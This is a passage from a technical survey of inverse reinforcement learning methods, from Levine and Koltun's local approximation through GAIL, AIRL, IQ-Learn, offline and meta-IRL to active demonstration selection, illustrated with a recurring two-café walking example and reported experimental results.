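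With continuous actions, Z becomes an integral over all possible motions. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) points out that computing Z exactly requires the complete policy for the current reward, and that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Z also changes whenever the reward does. If the transition probabilities are unknown, trial and error can replace the exact calculation. But if each policy takes a million steps to learn and the reward needs 200 adjustments, the inference takes 200 million steps.

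In 2010 Dvijotham and Todorov avoided the repeated planning by learning the value of each state directly. But the designer has to supply features that describe values well, and Levine and Koltun object that these are hard to construct and don't carry over to other tasks. A street's value, unlike its reward, also depends on everything beyond the street.

### Looking only near the demonstration

Levine and Koltun's own remedy is to approximate Z using only trajectories close to the demonstrated one. Let u be the list of all actions in a demonstration. The method computes the slope g of the return at u and the matrix H of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the return curves. It then replaces the return near u by the quadratic function with the same slope and curvature. The exponential of such a function is a Gaussian bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. The log-likelihood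 becomes

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln |−H| − (d/2) ln 2π,

where d is the number of action variables. At a peak H is negative, so the first term penalises rewards under which a small change to the demonstrated actions would have improved the return. The second term favours rewards that make the peak steep.

Suppose the return depends only on the walker's pace u and equals −(k/2)(u − c)², where c is the preferred pace and k is how much the walker minds departing from it. The formula then reduces to a Gaussian with mean c and variance 1/k. If the walker walks at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second on three mornings, the best fit is c = 1.4 and k = 37.5. A walker whose pace varied less would get a larger k.

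The demonstrations now need to be only *locally* optimal, which means that no small change would improve them. A driver who takes an unnecessarily long route but handles every bend perfectly still provides good information about bends. However, the approximation ignores the choice between the near café and the far one, because no small change turns a walk to one into a walk to the other. In the earlier examples, that choice was all the evidence. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that other methods can extract more from each demonstration when the demonstrations are globally optimal.

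They tested the method on a plane with one rewarding spot surrounded by four pits. From 16 locally optimal paths it recovered a reward close to the true one, while maximum entropy IRL on a grid did not converge to the right policy no matter how many such paths it received. On a simulated robot arm, the grid-based method became intractable beyond two links, but the local method's running time grew moderately. Sixteen human driving demonstrations of 13 seconds each were enough to reproduce aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles with some distortion. The learned tailgater, for example, averaged 97.5 km/h, while the human averaged 115.3 km/h.

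These experiments used no trial runs during inference because the method works from the equations of motion. Those equations must be known and differentiable, and the features must be smooth. The method as published covers only actions whose outcomes are certain.

### Estimating the constant by sampling

If the equations of motion are unknown, the learner can estimate Z from trial runs. Draw M trajectories from some distribution q and compute

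Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(R(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

Dividing by q corrects for q producing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is right on average but can be very poor if q rarely produces trajectories that contribute much to Z. Suppose the trial runs go to the near café 99 times in 100. A batch of 100 then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no far walk, in which case the estimate of Z is 2.75 instead of 7.77. The learner can then also raise r_F indefinitely, making the demonstrated far walks look ever more likely without raising the estimate of Z. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, often ran into this problem and added the demonstrations to the samples to stop it.

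The ideal q is proportional to exp(R), the very distribution the learner is trying to find. Guided cost learning therefore improves q and the reward together:

1. Run the current policy a few times.
2. Use all runs so far to estimate Z, and adjust the reward to make the demonstrations more likely.
3. Fit a simple local model of the dynamics to the latest runs, and use it to improve the policy a little under the new reward.
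4. Return to step 1.

The reward thus changes while a single policy is still in training, which saves most of the trial runs.

In one experiment, a robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack. The researchers' hand-written reward had produced a motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. For guided cost learning, they demonstrated the task by moving the arm by hand, 25 to 30 times according to the paper's main text and 20 according to its appendix. After 90 trial runs of 100 steps each, or seven and a half minutes of motion in total, the robot succeeded every time. Relative entropy IRL, a 2011 method that draws its samples from a fixed distribution, never succeeded with 100 runs.

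The reward was a neural network that took the position and velocity of the robot's gripper as input, so nobody had to design features. This flexibility makes the ambiguity of IRL worse, so Finn and colleagues penalised rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory and rewards that fail to rise as a demonstration proceeds. The learned reward was still sometimes useful only near the runs that produced it. When the robot poured almonds into a cup, the policy trained along with the reward moved 84.7 per cent of them to the target. A new policy, trained on the finished reward for new cup positions, moved 34 per cent. Finn and colleagues suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the reward in such cases. This is reasonable for pouring almonds, but it gives up the main reason for inferring a reward.

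### Training against a classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) showed how to imitate a demonstrator without first inferring a reward. They proved that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy IRL and then training a policy on it amounts to matching the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times a policy visits each state and takes each action there. GAIL does this matching directly. It trains a classifier D to estimate the probability that a given state and action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. In each round, the learner runs its policy, updates the classifier on the new data, and changes the policy so that the classifier more often misclassifies its behavior as the demonstrator's.

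On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, GAIL matched the demonstrator after seeing four demonstrations of about 50 steps each. It scored 4,516 to the demonstrator's 4,463, while behaviour cloning on the same data scored −494, worse than random actions. Besides the roughly 200 demonstrated steps, GAIL needed 500 rounds of 50,000 environment steps, or 25 million in all. Ho and Ermon say that the method does not use interaction particularly efficiently. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where with four demonstrations it scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, compared with −4 for the demonstrator.

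GAIL does not return a usable reward. During training, −ln D works as one because it is high wherever behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. But once the learner matches the demonstrator, the optimal classifier outputs D = ½ everywhere, so −ln D is 0.69 for every state and action and does not favour any behaviour over another.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), keep the contest but give the classifier a fixed form. They let D stand for the probability that the data came from the demonstrator, and set

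D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to learn. At the end D is again ½ everywhere, but this now implies exp(f) = π(a|s), where π has become the demonstrator's policy. The information therefore survives in f. For the walker, f is ln 0.7 = −0.36 for going far and ln 0.3 = −1.20 for going near, a difference of 0.85, as in the earlier maximum entropy fit.

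This f still isn't a good reward for new circumstances, because it rewards setting off for the far café as such. If roadworks lengthen the route to ten steps, f is still higher for going far, and the machine repeats the walker's old habit. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h can absorb any potential shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state, g recovers it up to an added constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this guarantee. Fu and colleagues' proof of it assumes that the environment is deterministic and that chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some single state can lead to either of them in one step.

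The café example does not meet the second condition. The last street before the far café leads only to the café, so nothing links the café to the other states. This is why the two pairs of rewards found earlier (1 and 2.28, and −0.51 and 0.41) fit the same walks, although both depend only on the state. If the walker could pause in any street, each street could lead either to itself or to the next place, and the links would be complete. How often the walker paused would then provide the missing information.

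The experiment with the disabled ant comes from this paper. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 with the disabled body, against −58.8 for the policy copied by GAIL. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, more than twice the score from the inferred reward. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' ordinary imitation tests, with 50 demonstrations per task, the unrestricted version scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah and the state-only version 892, below the 988 they list for random actions.

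Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing AIRL's results. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) reports that AIRL reached about 1 per cent of the demonstrator's return on a hopping robot and 17 per cent on the ant, even after a search for good settings. Xu and colleagues were comparing AIRL with their own method, but researchers often complain that adversarial training is unstable.

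### Planning a few steps at a time

Xu and colleagues' alternative borrows a technique from control engineering. A receding-horizon controller plans only the next K steps, carries out the first, and then plans again from the state it reaches. At each step of the task, receding-horizon IRL tries many sequences of K actions in a simulator and gives more weight to those with better results under the current reward. It compares the states they lead to with the next K steps of the demonstrations and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. The demonstrations need no action labels because the method compares only states.

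K determines how much interaction the method uses. On the hopping robot, whose task lasts 1,000 steps, the score with K = 5 quickly reached about 1,100 and then stopped improving. With K = 20 it passed 3,000 in fewer than a million environment steps. With K = 100 it took more than ten million steps to pass 3,000 and ended barely higher, at 3,083. The demonstrator scored 3,222. A short horizon requires less interaction but misses consequences that take longer to appear, so whoever sets K has to know roughly how far ahead the demonstrator was looking.

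The method also allows for one kind of imperfect demonstration, in which the demonstrator intends the right action but random Gaussian noise corrupts it. With strong noise on the hopping robot, it retained 96 per cent of the noisy demonstrator's return, against 43 per cent for the best competitor. Xu and colleagues concede that human errors may follow other patterns, such as those caused by limited planning. The method also needs a more capable simulator than GAIL or AIRL, one that can restart from any point in the middle of the task, which is easy in a computer model but not on a real robot.

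### Learning from recordings alone

In medicine, nobody may try out a half-trained policy on patients, and there is no trustworthy simulator of them. Such cases call for inferring the reward from a fixed set of recordings. In 2012, Klein and colleagues proposed an early approach that turned IRL into a classification problem. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the value of that action under reward weights w is w · μ(s, a). The classifier uses this value as the action's score and predicts the highest-scoring action in each state. The weights that best predict the demonstrator's actions also serve as the reward weights.

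For the cafés, μ is (1, 0) for going near and (0, 0.81) for going far, and a classifier that usually predicts "far" needs 0.81 w_F > w_N. The learner doesn't need to plan, because the recordings already show what happens when the demonstrator carries on as usual. But they don't show what follows from actions the demonstrator never took, such as where the other street leads if the demonstrator always goes far. The learner has to fill that gap with recordings of other people or with a rule of thumb.

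The same group published a variant in 2013 that puts fewer limits on the classifier. It treats the scores of an ordinary classifier as values Q and obtains the reward of each recorded transition by subtraction,

r = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the classifier's choice in the next state. A further round of supervised learning extends the reward to other states. The weak point is that a classifier's scores matter only in comparison with each other. Adding 5 to the scores of both cafés changes no prediction, but it adds 5 to the reward for leaving the doorstep and takes 4.5 from the reward for arriving there. This is potential shaping once more, and here an accident of training decides its size.

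*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) uses calculus instead. The method first fits a policy with adjustable parameters to the recordings by behaviour cloning. If those parameters are optimal, a small change to any of them leaves the expected return unchanged to first order. This gives one linear equation in Q for each parameter, and the solutions include every value function under which the policy could be optimal. The method then picks, from the corresponding rewards, the one under which deviating from the policy reduces the expected return most. A policy with more parameters rules out more rewards, but Metelli and colleagues show that even one with a separate parameter for every state and action leaves as many degrees of freedom as there are states.

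For the walker, the equation is 0.7 × 0.3 × Q_far − 0.3 × 0.7 × Q_near = 0, so the two cafés must be equally good. Ng and Russell's condition gave the same tie, because neither method allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. In continuous problems, the method computes values only for recorded states and actions and estimates other values from the nearest recorded ones, which works only where the recordings are dense.

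Chan and van der Schaar's approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL) also works from recorded data. One neural network gives a mean and a spread for the reward of each state and action, and another gives Q. The two are trained together to make the demonstrated actions likely for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with those Q values, keep the reward distribution close to the prior, and make the differences Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) along the recordings plausible under that distribution. AVRIL needs recorded actions and at least two consecutive steps. Because it trains the reward distribution only on recorded states, the spread it gives elsewhere depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

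### One function for both reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, derive the reward from Q as well, but within the maximum causal entropy framework that underlies GAIL. By the formulas for that framework, Q determines the values V and the policy. It also determines the reward,

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

GAIL's contest between a policy and a classifier therefore reduces to a search for a single function. IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises

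E_demo[r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where the first average runs over the demonstrations and s₀ is a starting state. The first part raises the reward of what the demonstrator did, with a quadratic penalty on large rewards. The second lowers the value of the starting state, which would otherwise rise if every action became attractive. The problem has a single optimum, and no adversarial training is necessary.

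When the walker's choice is treated as a one-step problem with α = 1, the best values are 0.17 for going far and −0.40 for going near, and the resulting policy goes far 64 times in 100 instead of 70. A larger α weakens the penalty and brings the policy closer to 70. The penalty also removes some of the freedom left by potential shaping, since it makes the average reward of the demonstrated choices zero here. However, that zero is a convention, and the walks provide no evidence for it.

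IQ-Learn came within 1 per cent of the demonstrator's score on the simulated HalfCheetah, using one demonstration and access to the environment. On Atari games, it used 20 demonstrations and about 300,000 environment steps to reach the demonstrator's level on Space Invaders and nearly reach it on Pong and Breakout. On the hopping robot, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

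IQ-Learn also works from recordings alone. With a single demonstration it matched the demonstrator on Acrobot, a simple task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and it did better than AVRIL on all three tasks in the comparison. In this mode the objective becomes

minimise −E_demo[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + E_demo[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]/(4α).

Since Q(s, a) − V(s) is the logarithm of the policy's probability for the demonstrated action, the first term is plain behaviour cloning. The second term distinguishes the method from cloning by tying together the values of consecutive states. Both terms use only states in the recordings, so the method has no direct evidence about any others. Computing the reward of a new action requires knowing which state it leads to, either from the environment or a model of it. Garg and colleagues add that the inferred rewards depend on the dynamics of the original environment,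 which makes them hard to transfer to another.

Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, by Zeng and colleagues (2023), first learns a model of the dynamics from recorded transitions. It then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, assuming that the demonstrator plans in the learned model. The model may be wrong where data are scarce, and planning may exploit its errors, so the method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. The method restores the planning loop that other methods avoid, but planning in a learned model takes only computing time. Transitions beyond the demonstrations don't have to come from an expert, but together the recordings must cover the states and actions that the expert visits.

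### Drift, and rewards that stop at the demonstrations

When a policy is copied from recordings, its errors do more damage in longer tasks. Suppose the policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, and an error takes it into states where it performs no better than chance for the rest of the task. It then loses about 5 steps on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 19 in a task of 200. The loss grows roughly with the square of the task length T. If the policy could recover from each error within a few steps, the loss would grow only in proportion to T.

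A policy can learn that recovery by practicing in the environment. In GAIL, when the policy strays into states the demonstrator never visited, the classifier detects them and the policy learns to return. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2021 that matching the demonstrator with such interaction keeps the worst-case loss proportional to T, while matching from recordings alone can leave it proportional to T². DAgger, an older method, also achieves linear growth, but the demonstrator must spend time specifying what to do in the states the learner reaches.

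For receding-horizon IRL, Xu and colleagues prove a bound that grows linearly with the task length T, using fixed demonstrations. If the mismatch over each K-step stretch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ε, the overall distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2). This distance never exceeds 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if ε is below two millionths. The bound also relies on the simulator, so it doesn't show that linear growth is possible without interaction.

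The conflict is less severe in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that cloning can keep its error from growing with the horizon when the total reward has a fixed limit and the learner's class of policies includes the demonstrator's policy and is not too complex. But their result applies to a policy in its original environment, and does not guarantee that an inferred reward will work in a new one.

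Interaction doesn't guarantee a good reward either. *BC-IRL* (Szot and colleagues, 2023) reports that maximum entropy rewards can overfit to the demonstrated states. The learning rule raises the reward where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the current policy goes, so the adjustments stop once the two coincide. By then, a flexible network may have learned high rewards in a narrow band along the demonstrated paths and nothing meaningful elsewhere. If the demonstrations come from a walker who always starts from home, such a reward could favour the usual pavement over the café, and it would give no guidance to someone starting from the station.

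BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates a policy under the current reward, measures how well the updated policy predicts the demonstrated actions, and adjusts the reward to improve that prediction. In difficult tests with new starting points or goals, its success rate was more than double that of the maximum entropy methods. It still needs action labels and practice in the environment. Each step also takes more computation, because the learner must calculate how a change in the reward would alter the policy update.

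### Language models, where the transitions are known

Text generation avoids much of this difficulty. The state is the text so far, and an action appends one *token*, a word or piece of a word, so the transition function is known and deterministic. The learner can restart from any point by copying the text up to there. It can also compute the exact reward r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for every token, including those the demonstrator didn't choose, because V is the kind of sum over the vocabulary that language models already compute. Practice takes computing time but carries no physical risk. The requirement to work without a simulator is therefore easy to meet, except when the text includes a reply from a person or the result of a web search, which the learner cannot predict.

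Language models also have plentiful demonstrations. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the usual way to train them on written examples, is behaviour cloning, because it raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the correct text before it. When the model writes on its own, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, so it can drift as a cloned driving policy does. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to this setting. As in the version of IQ-Learn that uses only recorded demonstrations, the objective is ordinary fine-tuning plus a term that ties the values of successive tokens together. They found that this gave a better combination of task performance and output variety than fine-tuning alone, even on a fixed dataset with no newly generated text.

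Other work has the language model practise, which takes little compute. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Li and colleagues train a reward and a language model together by comparing the demonstrated answers with answers the model generates. Sun and van der Schaar describe a pitfall of such comparisons in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024). If people or a different model wrote the demonstrations, a classifier can separate them from the learner's text by superficial habits of style, and the resulting reward favours those habits over quality. They get better results by comparing the same model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial IRL to worked solutions of mathematics problems and obtained a reward for each token, which they used to train a model and to choose among its attempts. A 2026 experiment extends IRL on language-model data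 to several imperfect demonstrators.

Knowing the transitions does not make the reward unique. Without discounting, the maximum entropy model implies that the return of a complete answer is the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator, plus a constant for each prompt. This fixes the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but not how the reward is divided between earlier and later tokens. It also does not separate what the demonstrator wanted from what they tended to write. If a mistake appears more often than the correct answer, its inferred reward is higher, however much text the learner has. Rewards learned from rankings of answers also need no simulator, and they can place a rare good answer above a common bad one.

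## Learning from a handful of demonstrations, from 2011

Language models have plenty of text to imitate, but a household robot may see a new chore only once or twice. Suppose an observer sees the walker once, heading for the far café, which has a red awning and stands on a corner. If the reward function has one number for each café, the walk suggests which number is larger. If it is a neural network that takes a photograph of the street as input, the same walk could reflect a preference for the coffee, red awnings or corners, and each preference would lead to a different choice in another town. The demonstration constrains the reward along one path, and a flexible network can assign almost any value elsewhere. Hand-picked features rule out most of these possibilities, but even with two features, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires about 1,750 trajectories.

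Other people's walks can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer has watched many neighbours walk routes of various lengths and learned that people here are of two kinds. Half value the near café at 1 and the far one at 5, and the other half have the opposite tastes. In the Boltzmann model at temperature 1, the first kind goes to the far café about 95 mornings in 100 and the second kind one or two. After seeing a newcomer walk to the far café once, the observer can be 98 per cent sure that the newcomer is of the first kind. One walk is enough because the neighbours' behaviour had already narrowed the possibilities to two. But the observer will also assign a newcomer who likes both cafés equally to one of the two kinds.

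### A shared prior over rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put this idea into a hierarchical model. An unknown distribution ψ describes how rewards vary across tasks. Each task m has its own reward ρ_m, drawn from ψ, and a demonstration d_m from someone who is Boltzmann-rational for that reward. Leaving out the temperatures, which the method also infers, the posterior is

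p(ψ, ρ₁, …, ρ_M | d₁, …, d_M) ∝ η(ψ) × Π_m ψ(ρ_m) p(d_m | ρ_m),

where η is the observer's initial belief about ψ. Each demonstration improves the estimate of ψ, which in turn improves the estimates for all the other tasks.

They tested the model on small random worlds with known transition probabilities, using one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, a method that assumed one reward for everybody produced better policies than the noisy demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model did clearly better than both. Its advantage grew as they added tasks, while the single-reward method slowly got worse.

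Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the Boltzmann formula "awkward and hard to justify". Their alternative infers the demonstrator's policy, then places a prior on how much return that policy loses compared with an optimal one. For a given loss, it includes every reward function under which the policy loses no more than that amount. This method doesn't need a formula for how the demonstrator makes mistakes, but the observer still has to specify in advance how large the loss is likely to be.

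Often nobody knows which demonstrations share a goal. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sort unlabelled trajectories into clusters. They alternate between estimating how likely each trajectory is to belong to each cluster and refitting each cluster's reward to its likely members. The user has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer that number too, using a Dirichlet process prior. Under this prior, a trajectory joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. If seven neighbours prefer the far café, two prefer the near one and the constant is 1, the next person has a prior probability of 0.7 of joining the first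 cluster, 0.2 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a new one. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method can efficiently estimate the reward behind a new trajectory from what it has already learned, which makes it an early form of few-shot inference.

These methods remain confined to small problems. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tested an implementation on a 10 by 10 grid. It perfectly separated the demonstrators by which of two rewards they had, scoring 1 on a standard measure of agreement between groupings. A maximum entropy baseline, which puts everyone in one group, necessarily scored 0.

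### Learning where to start

In a neural network, the starting weights can serve as a prior. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for weights θ from which a few small adjustments, based on a few demonstrations, give a good reward for a new task. Their method, MandRIL, minimises

Σ_i L_i^test(θ − α∇L_i^train(θ)),

where L_i is the maximum entropy loss on task i, the negative log-likelihood of its demonstrations. The method splits each training task's demonstrations into two sets. It takes a gradient step of size α to fit the first set, and measures how well the adjusted reward predicts the second. It then changes θ to improve that prediction across all training tasks.

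Ordinary pretraining would minimise the sum of L_i(θ), which for our two kinds of neighbours would produce a compromise reward that suits neither. MandRIL's objective instead favours starting weights from which one walk moves the reward a long way in a useful direction. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking a few gradient steps from θ is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. For deep networks this is only a loose analogy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

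In the first test, the network had to infer rewards from pictures of a grid world that contained a goal object and two obstacles. The penalty was 8 for entering an obstacle, 2 for crossing grass and 1 for crossing dirt. After training on 1,000 tasks, MandRIL was given demonstrations of a new task in one layout, and the experimenters scored its inferred reward on a different layout of the same objects. MandRIL's rewards were much better than those of a network trained from scratch when there were fewer than ten demonstrations, and about equal when there were 20 or more.

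In the second test, an agent had to find objects in simulated houses, or pick them up and carry them somewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. In houses it had never seen, the agent succeeded in 82.6 per cent of tasks with MandRIL's reward, against 76.5 per cent with training from scratch and 73.3 per cent with ordinary pretraining. The learned prior therefore raised success by about six percentage points over training from scratch, while ordinary pretraining on the same data lowered it by about three. Training from scratch did well here partly because it could use every view in the new house, about 2,258 images on average. Both MandRIL and training from scratch plan over a grid with known transitions at every gradient step, and MandRIL also has to differentiate through that planning.

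### Inferring a hidden task variable

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, dispensed with the grid, the known transitions and the need to know which demonstrations belong to the same task. Their method, PEMIRL, describes each task by a hidden variable m, which consists of a few numbers. In the café example, one number would do, to indicate the walker's kind. An inference network q(m|τ) estimates m from a demonstration τ, a reward network computes f(s, a, m), and a policy network chooses actions given the state and m. The first two networks learn to maximise

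−E_m[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m))] + E_{m, τ∼p_f(τ|m)}[log q(m|τ)].

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises differences between p_E, the demonstrators' behaviour in task m, and p_f, the behaviour that the maximum entropy model predicts from the reward f. PEMIRL reduces this divergence with AIRL's adversarial training, adding m as an input. With this term alone, the networks could ignore m and learn one average reward. The second term prevents this because it is high only if q can recover m from the behaviour that the reward produces. In a maze test, removing the second term reduced the average return from −14.1 to −39.2.

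Inferring the reward for a new task then takes one demonstration and one pass through the inference network, so it requires no simulator. For the maze, training PEMIRL took about 32 million simulated steps. Training a policy on the inferred reward took another 5.4 million, compared with 4 million for the true reward.

The maze, sweeping and mug-pushing environments each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. The simulated ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so its tests hardly measure generalisation to new goals. When the environment stayed the same, inferring a reward brought little benefit. In the maze, PEMIRL's policy scored −7.4, and an imitation method that used the same kind of hidden variable but no reward scored −6.7. The reward helped when the experimenters moved the maze's barrier to the other side after the demonstration. Copied policies then scored about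 −29, while a policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, not far from the expert's −5.4. For an ant with two disabled legs, the best copied policy scored −28, a policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, and the expert scored 331.

PEMIRL assumes that all tasks have the same transition probabilities during training. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on this family of methods, lets tasks differ in their transitions and starting states as well as in their rewards.

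### How few is few?

| Experiment | Training tasks | Training demonstrations | Demonstrations of each new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | none; 20 tasks inferred together | none | 1 |
| MandRIL, grid world | 1,000 | exact behaviour of the best policy | 1 or more |
| MandRIL, houses | 1,004 | about 5,000, at five per task | 5 |
| PEMIRL | 100 (ant: 2) | number not reported | 1 |

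The phrase "from a single demonstration" refers only to the last column. In the grid world, Xu and colleagues stored the optimal policy and its exact state visits for every training task, which amounts to an unlimited supply of demonstrations. For the houses, we can roughly estimate how many new tasks it would take to save as many demonstrations as the training set used. If a prior reduces the need from 20 demonstrations to five, as the grid-world results might suggest, it saves 15 per new task, so saving the 5,000 used in training would take about 330 new tasks. By the same estimate, supervised reward inference would need far more new tasks to make up for its 128,000 training demonstrations.

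More training tasks do not correct a wrong behaviour model. MandRIL and PEMIRL are trained without true rewards as labels. They score a reward by how well it predicts demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, which treats mistakes as random. Suppose all the neighbours believe that the far route takes four steps when it takes two. Someone who values the near café at 1 and the far one at 2.28 will then go far about 62 times in 100, and an observer who assumes they know the true distance will infer 1.85 for the far café. The observer will underestimate everyone's taste for the far café by 19 per cent. Adding more neighbours concentrates the prior around the wrong value, which biases the estimate for each newcomer. Yu and colleagues' experiments couldn't expose this problem, because their demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward.

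### Asking for the right demonstrations

A learner that can influence which demonstrations it gets may need fewer of them, even without data from other people. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that serves one person in a long series of tasks. Each task has a known reward R, such as one for parking the car. The person also has an unknown reward θ, which stays the same across tasks and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one for θ + R by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy.

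The machine keeps an ellipsoid of candidate values for θ and acts optimally for its centre. Every surprise shows that the true θ lies on one side of a plane through that centre. The machine discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown numbers in θ, this shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). A cut never removes candidates very close to the true θ, so the volume can't shrink for ever. The total number of surprises is therefore at most

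2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

however many tasks there are and in whatever order they come. With average rewards on a scale from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 48 surprises for two unknown numbers and about 48,000 for 64. Amin and colleagues also show that no method can avoid a number of surprises proportional to d in the worst case.

If the machine can design the tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations. It can put the person in a state and let them either stay there or move to a reference state with reward 0. It then adds a known bonus for staying and observes whether they stay. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards, so seven rounds are enough to find a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Because each demonstration reveals the person's choices in every state, the same seven rounds cover all the states.

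Both results assume that the person never errs. A single wrong answer can permanently discard the half that contains the true reward. A complete policy also provides much more information than a single trajectory. When the person instead shows single trajectories, starting from the state where the machine went wrong, the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) allows for random mistakes. Its learner can only choose among a fixed set of environments, which have the same reward but different transition probabilities. The earlier café example shows why this choice helps. The reward pairs (1, 2.28) and (−0.51, 0.41) fit the walks on the two-step route equally well, but on a ten-step route the first predicts 45 far walks in 100 and the second 66. Enough walks on both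 routes would therefore distinguish the two pairs, which no number of walks on the two-step route alone could do.

The learner begins by cycling through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the environment that promises the most new information. It measures information by how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a small change in each component of the reward, compared with what earlier demonstrations have already revealed about that component. After n rounds of m trajectories each, with high probability, the regret in the worst environment of the set is at most of the order of

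d⋆ d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent components of the reward that the environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of trajectories roughly halves the regret. The number of environments affects the length of the first phase, but it doesn't appear in this rate. For an environment outside the set, there is a further error from any component that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

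In an experiment with 100 random mazes, active selection performed as well with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. However, the version that achieved it skipped the first phase, which the proof requires. The full two-phase version matched its performance only after about 60 trajectories. The learner often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. Choosing among environments brought no benefit when they all gave the same information about the reward.

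The method has so far run only on small worlds with finitely many states. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in known features and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known temperature. Villin and colleagues extend it to demonstrators who depart from that model, which adds an error proportional to how suboptimal they are.

### Models that score progress

Large pretrained networks offer another kind of prior for robots that work from camera images. Many recent systems adapt a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed, usually as a number from 0 to 1. Increases in this number can then serve as a reward. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of such systems, distinguishing models meant for many tasks from models fitted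 to one.

Most of the many-task models take the goal from a sentence. ReWiND (2025) learns from progress labels and instructions, RoboReward (2026) extends supervised scoring to a wide range of tasks, and Robometer (2026) adds comparisons between trajectories to learn from failures. These models must recognise whether a robot is achieving a stated goal, but they don't have to infer the goal from behaviour. A few others do use behaviour. GVL (2025) and ProgressLM (2026) can judge progress using visual context or reference demonstrations. XIRL (2022) aligns videos of different bodies doing the same task and builds a reward for reaching their shared goal.

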